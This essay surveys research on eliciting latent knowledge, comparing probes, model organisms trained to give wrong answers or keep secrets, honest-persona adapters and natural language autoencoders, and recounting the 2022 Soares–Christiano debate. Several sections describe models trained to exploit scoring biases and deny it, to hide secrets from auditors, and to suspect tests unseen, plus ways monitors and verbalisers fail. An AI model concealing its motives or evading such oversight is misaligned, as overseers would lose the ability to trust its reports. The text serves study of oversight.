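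A year later Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is not special in the way CCS requires. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains the letter z. Let a probe output h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Its loss on every question is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0,

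which is the best possible. They also proved that, with a small correction to the loss, anyone can turn any probe into one that gives arbitrary answers and has the same loss. The loss therefore cannot choose between probes, just as the training loss could not choose between the direct translator and the human simulator, and inductive bias decides.

The proofs do not show that training will find a bad probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does. They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes then did no better than chance at telling good reviews from bad ones. In many of the 50 training runs, CCS instead identified the added word perfectly.

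In a more realistic version, each prompt mentioned whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt only described Alice's general outlook, almost half of the CCS probes still reproduced her opinion on texts about companies, though they did fairly well on other texts. These probes are a simple example of a reporter that Christiano and colleagues had worried about, one that gives the conclusions of some observer whom the predictor represents.

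Researchers have since tried to repair the approach. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) sorts the pairs of texts into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, so that a prominent feature such as Alice's opinion drops out along with "Yes" and "No". In 2025, Wen and colleagues tried a different method, internal coherence maximisation, which has a language model label examples itself and searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. With small training sets, a model fine-tuned on these labels did as well as one fine-tuned on correct labels.

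Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that such results came from convenient data. They therefore used less convenient data to test CCS, other probes and a variant of Wen's method that needs less compute and labels examples in repeated rounds. The predictors were Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the reporters were probes or prompts that had no access to the correct labels. To test transfer from easy to hard, they trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and applied it to harder tasks, such as judging solutions to mathematics problems.

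When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation reduced accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods. The researchers also asked whether political claims were factually correct, and every method except one kind of combined probe followed a claim's political leaning more closely than its factual correctness.

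Another test resembles the vault, where successful thefts would be rare in any sample of data. The task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing examples of which 99 or 100 per cent were safe. Scores are given as AUROC, the chance that a reporter ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence of commands above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. No method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons did not use the examples, and it scored 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller one.

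The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these could go unnoticed in real use, since people would turn to such methods when they have no answers to check against. The researchers did not test any method that fine-tunes the model, so Wen's full procedure may do better than the related method they tested, which needs less compute.

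### Models trained to answer wrongly

When CCS fails, the model may simply not know the answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, reduced this doubt by training models to know the answers. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly if the name Alice appears in the prompt, but makes a systematic mistake if the name is Bob. In addition problems with Bob's name, for instance, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 25 + 31 = 66 true.

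The overseer in this experiment can trust the labels only on easy questions that mention Alice. The researchers therefore trained probes, called reporters, on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For addition, they measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number.

Scored against the truth, a probe trained on Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 on his hard questions. A probe trained on correct labels had an average of 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best reporter closed 75 per cent of this gap, reaching about 0.79. It closed 89 per cent when the questions changed from Alice's to Bob's but did not also get harder. CCS closed 54 per cent of the gap in the harder test, but only 15 per cent when trained on all the prompts without labels, as its inventors intended.

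The probes worked best on the middle layers. In the later layers their answers became less predictable, as though the model computed the correct answer and then converted it into Bob's. Mallen and colleagues changed the models' weights as little as possible, which may have left the correct answer easy to find. Training that rewarded Bob's mistakes from the beginning might make it harder to find.

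They also tried a simple statistical anomaly detector. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and measured how far each new case fell from it. Without any examples of wrong answers, the detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Unlike the method ARC hopes for, it has no explanation of the usual answers, so it cannot tell a harmless change from a dangerous one. Every untruthful answer also came with the same cue in the prompt, whereas tampering with a vault would come with no such cue.

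Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues' measurement tampering benchmarks, which include the miniature vault described earlier, test generalization from trustworthy to tampered measurements instead of from easy to hard cases. The predictor is a model trained to forecast several measurements of an outcome. The overseer sees the measurements but not the outcome itself. The reporter, a probe or a fine-tuned model, trains only on cases where the measurements are reliable, and is then tested on whether it still predicts the real outcome when they are not.

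This setup is closer to the original story, but Mallen and colleagues point out that nobody trained the models to know the true outcome, which makes them a poorer stand-in for a system that knows more than its overseers. If a reporter fails, the predictor may never have represented the outcome. The quirky-model experiments take the idea of a small set of trusted examples from the benchmarks and train the missing knowledge into the models. Roger later worked with Canavan's group on its stress tests.

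### Learning from a weaker judge

OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong study, with Collin Burns again as first author, had no separate reporter. A small model played the overseer by labeling the examples, and could not tell which of its labels were wrong. A large model trained on those labels was both predictor and reporter. The study tested whether the large model would learn to copy the small model's mistakes or use its existing knowledge to answer correctly.

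*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports that the large student model avoided some of its small teacher's errors but not all of them, and that it recovered more of the truth if it had first trained without labels on material related to the task. That fits the idea that a model corrects its teacher when the right concept is already prominent in its activations and the teacher's mistakes would be more complicated to learn. The human simulator remains a worry because a small model's mistakes may be harder to imitate than a person's, since the large model has read a great deal of human text and learned what people tend to get wrong.

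*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, from August 2026, tries to address the remaining mistakes, especially systematic ones such as rewarding flattery. Each training prompt describes whoever is judging the answer. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a very good judge, of a kind the model never trained with.

One of its two experiments used single-digit addition. The prompt contains a problem and a user's answer, and the model must say whether the answer is right. The reward depends on a number s, the judge's suggestibility:

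| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If the values are evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so a model that can't see s earns as much by always agreeing as by always being honest. This is a simple case of the tie between two reporters. A model that can see s does best by being honest with strict judges and agreeing with suggestible ones. The researchers then test this second model with s = 0, a stricter judge than any in training.

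The model, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers under this method and 47.9 per cent after ordinary training on the same rewards. Its overall accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 per cent. In six of nine training runs the model learned to follow the description, but in the other three it kept agreeing with the user.

The other experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on political articles, each written from one of four slanted viewpoints. When the articles' viewpoints were named in training and the label "unbiased" was used in testing, the model was even-handed on 64.8 per cent of paired questions, compared with 49.8 per cent without labels. The original model scored 82.0 per cent before this training, so the method restored only part of the lost even-handedness.

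Neither experiment has an overseer who is ignorant in the way the vault's owners are. The formula for the addition reward uses the right answer, and the strict judge is only slightly beyond the range of judges in training. For the vault, the description would have to specify a judge who knows things that no person knows. A model could interpret that as an exceptionally careful human who watches the same video, and it would then answer as the human simulator does.

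### Secrets and confessions

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they know it. The first gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing the instruction's content. The third gives advice that fits a user of a particular gender but claims not to know the user's gender.

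Cywiński and colleagues compared techniques for eliciting a secret that a language model keeps. The secret-keeping model plays the role of the predictor, and the secret is what the overseer cannot see. A smaller language model, the auditor, has to guess the secret using an elicitation technique. Some techniques work only through the secret-keeper's text, and others read its activations. The largest secret-keeper had 70 billion parameters, and its auditor had 8 billion. They tuned the techniques on one set of prompts and tested them on another, but they did not grade the secrets from easy to hard.

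The most effective techniques used only text and placed the model in situations that its secrecy training had not covered. With them, the auditor correctly guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time, but they worked less well on the secret word, which training had suppressed very specifically. Techniques that read activations also beat the simplest baseline in most settings, though by less. One reason for the smaller improvement is that a model that refuses a question outright may never retrieve the secret while doing so, leaving nothing to find in its activations.

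An earlier draft of the paper illustrates a danger of planting knowledge. There, the models with the secret word and the known gender were trained almost entirely on material related to their secrets. This biased their activations in general towards the secret, which made the activation-based techniques look unrealistically good at finding the word. The researchers then mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation and got the more modest results.

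Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, built a reporter from the secret-keeping model itself. They added a small set of parameters, called an adapter, that stays off during the model's ordinary work and so cannot affect it. After the model replies to a user, they switch the adapter on, and the same model, now with an "honest persona", reviews what it has just written.

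To get training data for the adapter, Dietz and colleagues have a stronger model write tasks with hidden instructions that tempt the first model to misbehave, for example by flattering the user. The stronger model then reviews the replies alongside the hidden instructions, which it can see. The researchers keep the cases in which the misconduct is certain but hard to see from the reply alone. The stronger model's role is similar to that of the human operator in ARC's game.

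They tested the persona on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit imaginary biases in its own scoring system and never to admit it. One of these biases was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. A reader can see the chocolate in a reply but cannot know that the model added it to earn a higher score. Half of the test replies showed such a bias.

| Reviewer | Biased replies caught | Clean replies passed |
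|---|---|---|
| The same model without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Persona trained on an ordinary model's replies | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Persona trained on seven unrelated kinds of misconduct | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The last row tests transfer. The training data for that row left out every kind of misconduct related to exploiting a score, and neither persona's training data contained the imaginary biases. In written reviews, the persona often named the particular bias involved. A reporter that only imitated an outside reviewer should have scored about as well as ordinary Llama, but this one scored far better.

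The persona may still not be reporting why the model wrote its reply. It shares the model's knowledge of the biases, so it could recognise them in any text, including somebody else's. One comparison in the paper supports this doubt. In some versions the adapter comes on only after the reply, so the persona has exactly the activations that produced the reply. Those versions had overall accuracies of 84.8 and 87.3 per cent, compared with 96.0 per cent for versions in which the adapter is also active while the model rereads the reply. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and published the best result from two to four wordings of the request for a review, so the figures may slightly overstate the method's accuracy.

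### Turning activations into text

Reading a model's own written reasoning would be simpler, but in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models do. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, try to put the activations themselves into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a short text z about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

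E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ],

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output and the double bars measure the distance between the two lists of numbers. No person labels anything, so there are no human mistakes for the verbaliser to copy.

Many entrants in ARC's contest had proposed a reporter of this kind, and the danger is again that its choice of words may carry hidden information. The loss does not require the text to be readable, and in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early experiments some runs drifted into garbled text while their scores improved. They now first train both copies on summaries written by another model, which keeps the text in ordinary English. They also checked for codes by rewording explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code in these systems, though the researchers expect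 that enough further training would produce one.

A trained autoencoder accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. In one test, a formula in the prompt rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The explanations had therefore identified something the model used to choose its answer, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for calling a state belief-like. The effect was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through the public version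 of the model.

In one case with no planted secret, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations repeatedly referred to the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, long before the model switched languages. The researchers guessed that some training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they found such data when they looked. Few of the other experiments confirm a reporter's output with evidence that the researchers did not already have.

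Another experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 realised that it was being tested. The autoencoders' explanations suggested that the model suspected a test in 16 per cent of cases on an evaluation of destructive actions during coding, although it never said so. The figure was 26 per cent on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1 per cent in real conversations. Because the model's actual suspicions cannot be observed directly, the researchers checked these measurements by making tests more realistic, or by pushing the model's activations towards or away from suspicion. The results moved in the expected direction or stayed level. On one test the explanations mentioned suspicion less often than the model did in its own output, so they miss some cases.

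For a test with a known answer, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in the same imaginary biases that Dietz and colleagues later studied in Llama. The model is the predictor, its motive is what the overseer cannot see, and the verbaliser is the reporter. An AI auditor succeeds if it finds the one motive behind all the odd behaviour. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3 per cent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder was trained on general text that did not mention the biases or the motive, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model and so already contained the planted knowledge. The result also depended on the layer. When an autoencoder was trained about two-thirds of the way through the network, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the motive.

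The explanations also contain false claims. One explanation, for a rhyme about a rabbit, quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training. People can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, and trust a claim more when it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring words.

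Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think the training goal is the problem. A good reconstruction shows that the text is enough to identify the activation, as a nickname identifies a person, but the text may still describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet simple probes did better at classifying the same activations.

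The same paper cites a finding by Li and colleagues that is more worrying for ELK. Existing benchmarks for verbalisers can be solved from the transcript alone, and verbalisers often report their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's. Such a verbaliser behaves much like a human simulator, because it works out what the text is and then writes what an intelligent reader would conclude.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed tests to account for this. They looked for facts that a model seems to pick up in order to predict text but cannot state when asked: a blogger's age group, when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked the predictor, Qwen3-8B, for each fact in 32 wordings, giving it either the document or the verbaliser's explanations of four to eight activations from the document.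 It was more accurate with the explanations for almost every wording.

This result is more convincing than most because nobody planted the knowledge. But Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen just by reading the documents, so the facts were available to a good enough reader. The test shows that a verbaliser can bring out what a weak model can't put into words, whereas ELK concerns cases where the reader is weaker than the model.

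Bazzani and Mossing also tracked their scores during training. Every score rose steeply over the first 100 steps. After that, the scores for a book's period and for the model's unspoken mathematical reasoning declined, although the reconstructions kept improving. These results measure the gap that Šekrst and Geld describe. To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewards true statements and penalises false ones. The explanations became more accurate, but with long use of the judge they also became vague and full of hedges, so Bazzani and Mossing now apply it only in the last 50 steps. The judge can only grade claims that someone can verify. For other claims, the method relies on the hope behind ARC's baseline strategy, that honesty about verifiable claims will carry over to the rest.

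A narrower use of the verbaliser looks more dependable. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests it on copies of a model trained to keep a secret word. The original model's activations were subtracted from each copy's, and the verbaliser described the difference. It recovered the word for most of the copies. This method requires a version of the model from before it had the secret. The vault's owners have no such version, because the predictor learned about diamonds and cameras in the same training that made it useful.

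### Planted knowledge and the worst case

In ARC's game a single failure is enough to defeat a method. The probe that reports "Banana" is a real failure, so it counts against CCS however well CCS does elsewhere. No number of successes counts as strongly in a method's favour. The quirky models and the honest persona show that models contain information worth reading beyond their outputs and that a reporter can work, but not that training must produce a working reporter.

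The successes are limited evidence because the experimenters needed known answers to score them. People could look up the answers to the hard addition problems, and the researchers wrote the imaginary biases themselves. A reporter that reasoned like a tireless and very well-informed person could therefore pass nearly every test whose answers people know. The breaker's improved human simulator is such a reporter, and it fails only on tricks that no person understands. Testing for that failure would require a model that knows something its experimenters do not, and they could confirm the reporter's answer only afterwards, as with the mismatched translations.

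Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to find, as the draft by Cywiński and colleagues accidentally showed. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that when a model's secret is easy to extract, a method's success is evidence of the model's weakness more than the method's strength. They have built test models that resist extraction for longer.

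Average scores are also a poor guide to how well a reporter would protect the vault. The honest persona missed 3.4 per cent of biased replies. Suppose the vault's search found 1,000 plans that would lose the diamond but leave a perfect picture, and a reporter missed the same share of them. The owners would reject 966 plans, but the search could still choose any of the other 34. If one of them had the most attractive video, the vault would carry it out. A search for good-looking plans doesn't come across the plans the reporter misjudges at random, and a longer search finds more of them.

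The experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of model size. Most used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and none of the researchers tried to find the size at which a human simulator becomes simpler than a direct translator.

A method that fails in the worst case could still be useful. Mallen and colleagues note that a reporter no more accurate than a person is useful if it makes different mistakes. ARC's emergency plan, which is to respond to an alarm from any one of many reporters, also depends on the reporters making different mistakes. Canavan and colleagues tried something similar but had the probes vote, combining 128 or 256 at a time. The combined probes sometimes did better than single ones but did not reliably overcome any of the three problems in the data, which suggests that many of the probes were making the same mistakes.

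## Did the two communities come closer?

The experiments on language models took their problem from theorists, but that alone does not show that agent foundations and machine-learning oversight research grew closer. Researchers can use the same words, work on the same problem, accept the same kinds of evidence, or work with one another, and one of these does not guarantee another. The evidence that the two communities grew closer is different for each, and for some there is not much.

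### The exchange of July 2022

The most direct argument between the two sides came about seven months after ARC posed the problem. In July 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI went through other researchers' plans for aligning AI and explained why he thought most of them missed the central difficulty, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to generalise far beyond its training, while whatever kept it aligned will not generalise as well. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people invented birth control once they were capable enough.

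Soares wrote his criticisms as dialogues with imaginary proponents. For ELK he used an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt, "because Paul was on vacation last time I tried to understand ELK." In this version of the plan, engineers train a second system, the "ELK head", alongside the main one. The head reports when the main system starts to contemplate deception, and an adversarial system uses those reports to bring out the bad behaviour so that gradient descent can correct it. The plan assumes that gradient descent can decode any intelligence it can create.

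Soares doubts that this would survive a sharp left turn, partly because the new abilities may not come from gradient descent. Much of what people can do is stored in their culture and textbooks rather than their genes. An AI system might likewise learn a great deal while it works, and engineers could not easily correct what it learned by adjusting its parameters.

Soares also expects the system's concepts to become unreadable quite suddenly. He imagines researchers scanning the brains of mammals throughout evolution. They decode the visual cortex and keep up reasonably well as far as the primates. Then the animals invent language and abstract mathematics, and tools built for vision are of little use for reading thoughts about topology. A reporter that did keep up would have to be very capable itself, and engineers would need some way to keep it honest through its own jump in capability. Soares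 agrees that a system that predictably answered questions truthfully after such a jump would be an enormous advance, but he denies that ELK makes any progress towards one.

Christiano replied in the comments that this was too vague to work on. ARC writes down specific ways a system could be capable far outside its training, such as having a causal model of the world that holds up in new conditions, reasoning validly through longer chains of deduction, or continuing to learn by trial and error after its release. It then asks whether a proposed reporter would fail in each case. Christiano had considered several sources of ability other than gradient descent, and some looked like real problems, but none seemed fatal to the approach.

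Christiano thought Soares's point about unreadable concepts said little more than that ELK might be unsolvable. ARC pictured a reporter that changes along with the predictor, not a separate mind that studies it from outside. If the reporter is honest before one step of gradient descent, the task is to find an honest one after that step. Christiano asked Soares to describe a computation for which this would not work.

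As an invented example of a possible answer, suppose the vault's predictor keeps a notebook after its training ends. Months later it discovers that the camera drops a frame whenever the lights flicker at a certain rate, and it records this in its own shorthand. Its forecasts now depend on that shorthand. The reporter learned to read the predictor's activations before the shorthand existed and hasn't been trained since, so it may miss a theft that uses the flicker, even if it was perfectly honest on the last day of training. One reader of the exchange described MIRI's picture similarly, saying that the model might think, act and learn for a billion subjective seconds between one gradient step and the next.

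Stated this way, the objection is one ARC could work on, and ARC had already listed versions of it. The 2021 report had set aside the case of a predictor that trains a smaller model while it works. ARC had also countered several contest entries by supposing that the predictor begins to reason in an entirely new way. Soares thought the plan assumed such cases away, while Christiano regarded them as cases to take up once the simpler one was solved.

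Another ARC researcher objected that Soares had misdescribed the aim, which was to get answers to enough narrow questions to judge how good an action's consequences would be. ARC did not expect to ask a system whether it was being deceptive, because the system might not know. ELK was meant as one part of outer alignment, which roughly means making sure that training rewards the right things. The sharp left turn belonged more to inner alignment, which concerns whether the system keeps pursuing what training rewarded.

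Soares had warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans. One reader still thought that critics should quote published work instead of arguing with imaginary paraphrases. Since Soares was answering a second-hand version, we can learn little from the exchange about whether ELK would survive a sharp left turn, but more about how each side thinks research should proceed.

### Whether the problem can be made concrete

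John Wentworth, who had posed the pointers problem, took up that disagreement. He summarised Christiano's approach, uncharitably by his own account, as assuming that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem is not the hard part. If it is the hard part, working only on failures that researchers can already describe will miss it. Wentworth wanted researchers to notice when similar obstacles recur across many strategies, and then to look for a precise statement of what the obstacles have in common. He compared ignoring such a pattern until someone has formalised it to refusing to guess whether an updated covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial is complete.

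Christiano replied that an obstacle is concrete if someone can give examples of it and explain why it makes particular approaches fail, even if it has not been formalised. He was happy to generalise from a set of such failures, and said that ARC does so every day. But he knew of no strategy that avoided all the ordinary difficulties and then failed because of a sharp left turn, so he did not believe anyone had arrived at the idea by noticing a pattern.

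Christiano illustrated this with an imaginary cryptographer who notices that existing secure communication schemes are vulnerable to man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone secretly relays and alters the messages between two people. The cryptographer sets out to improve how people obtain each other's keys. A sceptic objects that the real problem is that security is hard, and that fixing a known attack overlooks the unknown ones. Christiano conceded that better key distribution would not solve security and that the sketch was unfair to Wentworth, but he argued that people who are good at security spend most of their time on concrete risks.

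Wentworth called this a good reply and said he basically accepted it, but in another branch of the discussion he maintained that Christiano's method ignores a whole class of useful evidence. A different reader added a third character to the story, an engineer with a quantum computer, whose attack exploits an assumption that every existing scheme shares. This is a fair complaint about the comparison because a list of known attacks tends to leave out shared assumptions, even though the sceptic in Christiano's story can't name a better use of the cryptographer's time.

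Later work gives some support to both men. ARC has struggled since 2022 to state precisely what it hopes for from anomaly detection and heuristic arguments, which fits Wentworth's view. In the other's favor, the vault story was concrete enough for other people to turn it into benchmarks, and eventually into a theorem, without waiting for a complete definition of knowledge.

Christiano thought each side found the other vague. He expected Soares and Yudkowsky to say that he was concrete about the parts that don't matter and pushed all the difficulty into the parts where he was still vague. He wrote that he had been around MIRI for a long time and probably understood its position better than almost anyone outside it, but he could not tell whether its researchers had an argument he was missing. So lack of contact was not the main obstacle, at least in his case.

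Some of the machine-learning researchers whom Soares criticised disagreed with his forecast, and better definitions alone would not settle that disagreement. Rohin Shah agreed that his own plans did not engage much with a sharp left turn, and said he thought one unlikely. His plan was to strengthen the overseers as much as possible so that they could detect problems in both a system's results and its reasoning. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20 per cent.

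### The spread of the name

ARC's term "eliciting latent knowledge" has spread further than its method. Papers led by Mallen and Finke use the term in their titles. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists another experiment that uses it, in which the knowledge is a secret word that the researchers planted in a model. They call the setting a proof of concept.

A paper can also use the name without tracing it to the original problem. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *MechELK* that Mallen and colleagues "formally introduced" the problem in 2023, and also credit them with contrast-consistent search. Both attributions are wrong. ARC posed the problem in 2021, and Burns and colleagues introduced the search method in 2022, which Mallen's group then tested alongside others. The reference list in *MechELK* includes neither earlier work.

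The method departs from the original problem as well. It has three stages:

1. **Locate.** A sparse autoencoder finds features that respond more strongly when the prompt ends in the correct answer than when it ends in a wrong one. The researchers also look for the layer where activations copied from the correct-answer prompt do most to make the model give that answer.
2. **Verify.** They nudge the activations along each feature's direction, and keep the features that make the correct answer more likely.
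3. **Elicit.** They add a weighted sum of those directions to the activations and let the model answer.

Each of the method's three stages uses the correct answer. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The method finds directions that make "Canberra" more likely, pushes the model along them, and counts a success if the model then says "Canberra". Someone who didn't know the capital couldn't run the method, and someone who was sure it was Sydney could run it with "Sydney" as the correct answer without any stage revealing the mistake. The vault's owner is in the same position as the second person, confident in a wrong answer.

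Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7 per cent, although the six results in their main comparison average 83.4. Either figure shows that they can steer a model towards an answer they already have. Their definition of latent knowledge requires only that some linear function of the activations rank the correct answer first while the model's output is wrong. It does not address whether an overseer could find that function without already knowing the answer.

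One paper with careless citations is weak evidence about a field, and other experimenters credit ARC properly. But it shows that someone can use the phrase, the test models and the baseline methods outside the situation that motivated them.

### Similar problems under other names

Other researchers pursue much the same aim without using the name. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a research plan that Jacob Steinhardt published in July 2026, begins with questions people would like to ask about an AI model, such as whether it has an objective it would not admit to if asked directly. Transluce, an independent research group that studies AI systems, wants to train an assistant whose answers to such questions people can "justifiably trust". The plan never mentions ARC or latent knowledge, though Steinhardt must know of both, because he co-wrote the paper that introduced contrast-consistent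 search.

The likelier reason is that the two projects are about different things. Transluce's questions concern the model itself, and a program can test them. To look for a hidden objective, the program takes a candidate goal and a kind of task, and has a language model invent examples of the task. Another language model estimates how often the tested model's replies advance the goal and how often it denies pursuing the goal. The program then outputs whether each figure is above 0.6. Transluce would train the assistant to predict which goals and tasks make both outputs "true".

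Whether the diamond is in the vault is a question about the world. Nobody can run a program on the predictor that returns the right answer, which is why the owners want the predictor's knowledge. Transluce restricts its claim to oversight questions that people can define well. ARC similarly restricts itself to narrow questions, but those need only have a clear answer, while Transluce's must also have a test that someone can run.

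Steinhardt's earlier post, *Oversight Assistants*, argues for the principle behind this, that most oversight tasks are hard to complete but easy to check. For example, it is difficult to construct a case in which a coding assistant inserts malware into a user's program, but people can see the malware once they have the case. When a reader asked about tasks that are not easy to check, Steinhardt hoped that complicated properties would reduce to simpler ones that are. ARC's builder had a similar hope for AI assistants that teach people science, and the breaker defeated it. The post also lists an open question very close to ELK, which is how to evaluate assistants when human judgement is unreliable.

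On the agent foundations side, the overlap is mostly about concepts. In the 2022 discussion, Wentworth described work on how systems represent abstractions internally and how those representations correspond to structures in the world. He wanted to prove theorems that would extend to new kinds of system and to test the claims on many existing ones. He said this looked like a much more ambitious version of interpretability research.

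Soares praised Wentworth's programme for addressing the real problem, although he doubted that it would succeed. He reasoned that if objective facts about the world determine which concepts are useful, researchers might recognise an alien mind's concepts even after it had changed how it describes the world. A direct translator would have to do the same. Yet Soares approved of Wentworth's programme and dismissed eliciting latent knowledge, because he judged each by whether it seemed to address a sudden jump in ability. The two projects could therefore share a problem without either side treating them as a joint effort.

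The 2026 impossibility theorem is the clearest case of work that belongs to both communities. Friedl and colleagues draw on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that acts optimally under every change in its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. They apply this result about ideal agents, which is in the style of agent foundations, to a question about training.

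But Friedl and colleagues leave open what would count as an honest answer when a question refers to something with no counterpart in the agent's model. So the theorem connects the two fields on the problem that several agents can fit the training equally well, but it doesn't address the mismatch of concepts, on which Wentworth and MIRI had spent most of their effort. Natural latents and condensation address that mismatch, though neither theory yet includes a training procedure.

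### What each side accepts as evidence

Friedl and colleagues explicitly ask for experiments. They want benchmarks similar to the measurement tampering ones, test models with hidden knowledge, and studies of whether honesty carries over from easy to hard questions. They cite the quirky models as an example of such work.

Influence in the other direction is harder to judge, because experimenters seldom set out to test a particular round of ARC's game. Still, failures that ARC had described in theory appeared in experiments when probes learned Alice's opinion and verbalisers reported their own knowledge. A search for another such failure, hidden codes in explanations, found little. Both kinds of result are useful to both communities. Two counterexamples that were very damaging in theory, the human simulator that becomes the simpler reporter as predictors grow and the careful robber, have no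 clear counterpart among the experiments. Both concern how the resources required grow with scale, which an experiment on one model of moderate size can't measure.

The need for a measurable result can lead researchers to choose problems other than ELK. For example, in Anthropic's recent paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery and deception. They correctly cite the 2021 ELK report as an example of a "hard-to-supervise" task, but explain that they chose failures with public benchmarks instead.

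For each benchmark they calculate how much of the possible improvement a method achieves,

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

and then take the geometric mean over the three to five benchmarks for that failure. Suppose a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third. The ordinary average is about 0.57, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.4. If the third figure is zero, so is the whole score.

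This is a small step towards ARC's standard, since excellent results elsewhere cannot make up for one complete failure. But the researchers choose the benchmarks before the agents start, whereas the breaker in ARC's game may describe any possible case. Chen and colleagues partly address this with a benchmark that the agents never see, and the leading method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. They also ran open-ended audits and tried the methods on models up to 4.7 times as large. These are sensible tests of whether an improvement generalises, but each still needs a judge that can recognise the bad behaviour.

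Chen and colleagues also give safety as a reason for not yet handing ELK to the agents. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that an automated researcher can be dangerous on hard-to-supervise tasks, because flawed human judgement lets its mistakes through. This is the problem ELK describes, in which the vault owners can't reliably judge what their security system has done.

The agents are also relevant to Soares's argument about abilities that come from outside gradient descent. Each agent starts every attempt in a fresh session and relies on a memory file of what it has tried, and five agents share a forum, a leaderboard and their code. The group improves at its task for up to 48 hours while the agents' parameters stay fixed. This is a modest example of gains that accumulate in records, as human knowledge does in textbooks. So far the records are easier to oversee than activations,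 because the agents must describe each method in a readable paper and a monitor compares the paper with the code.

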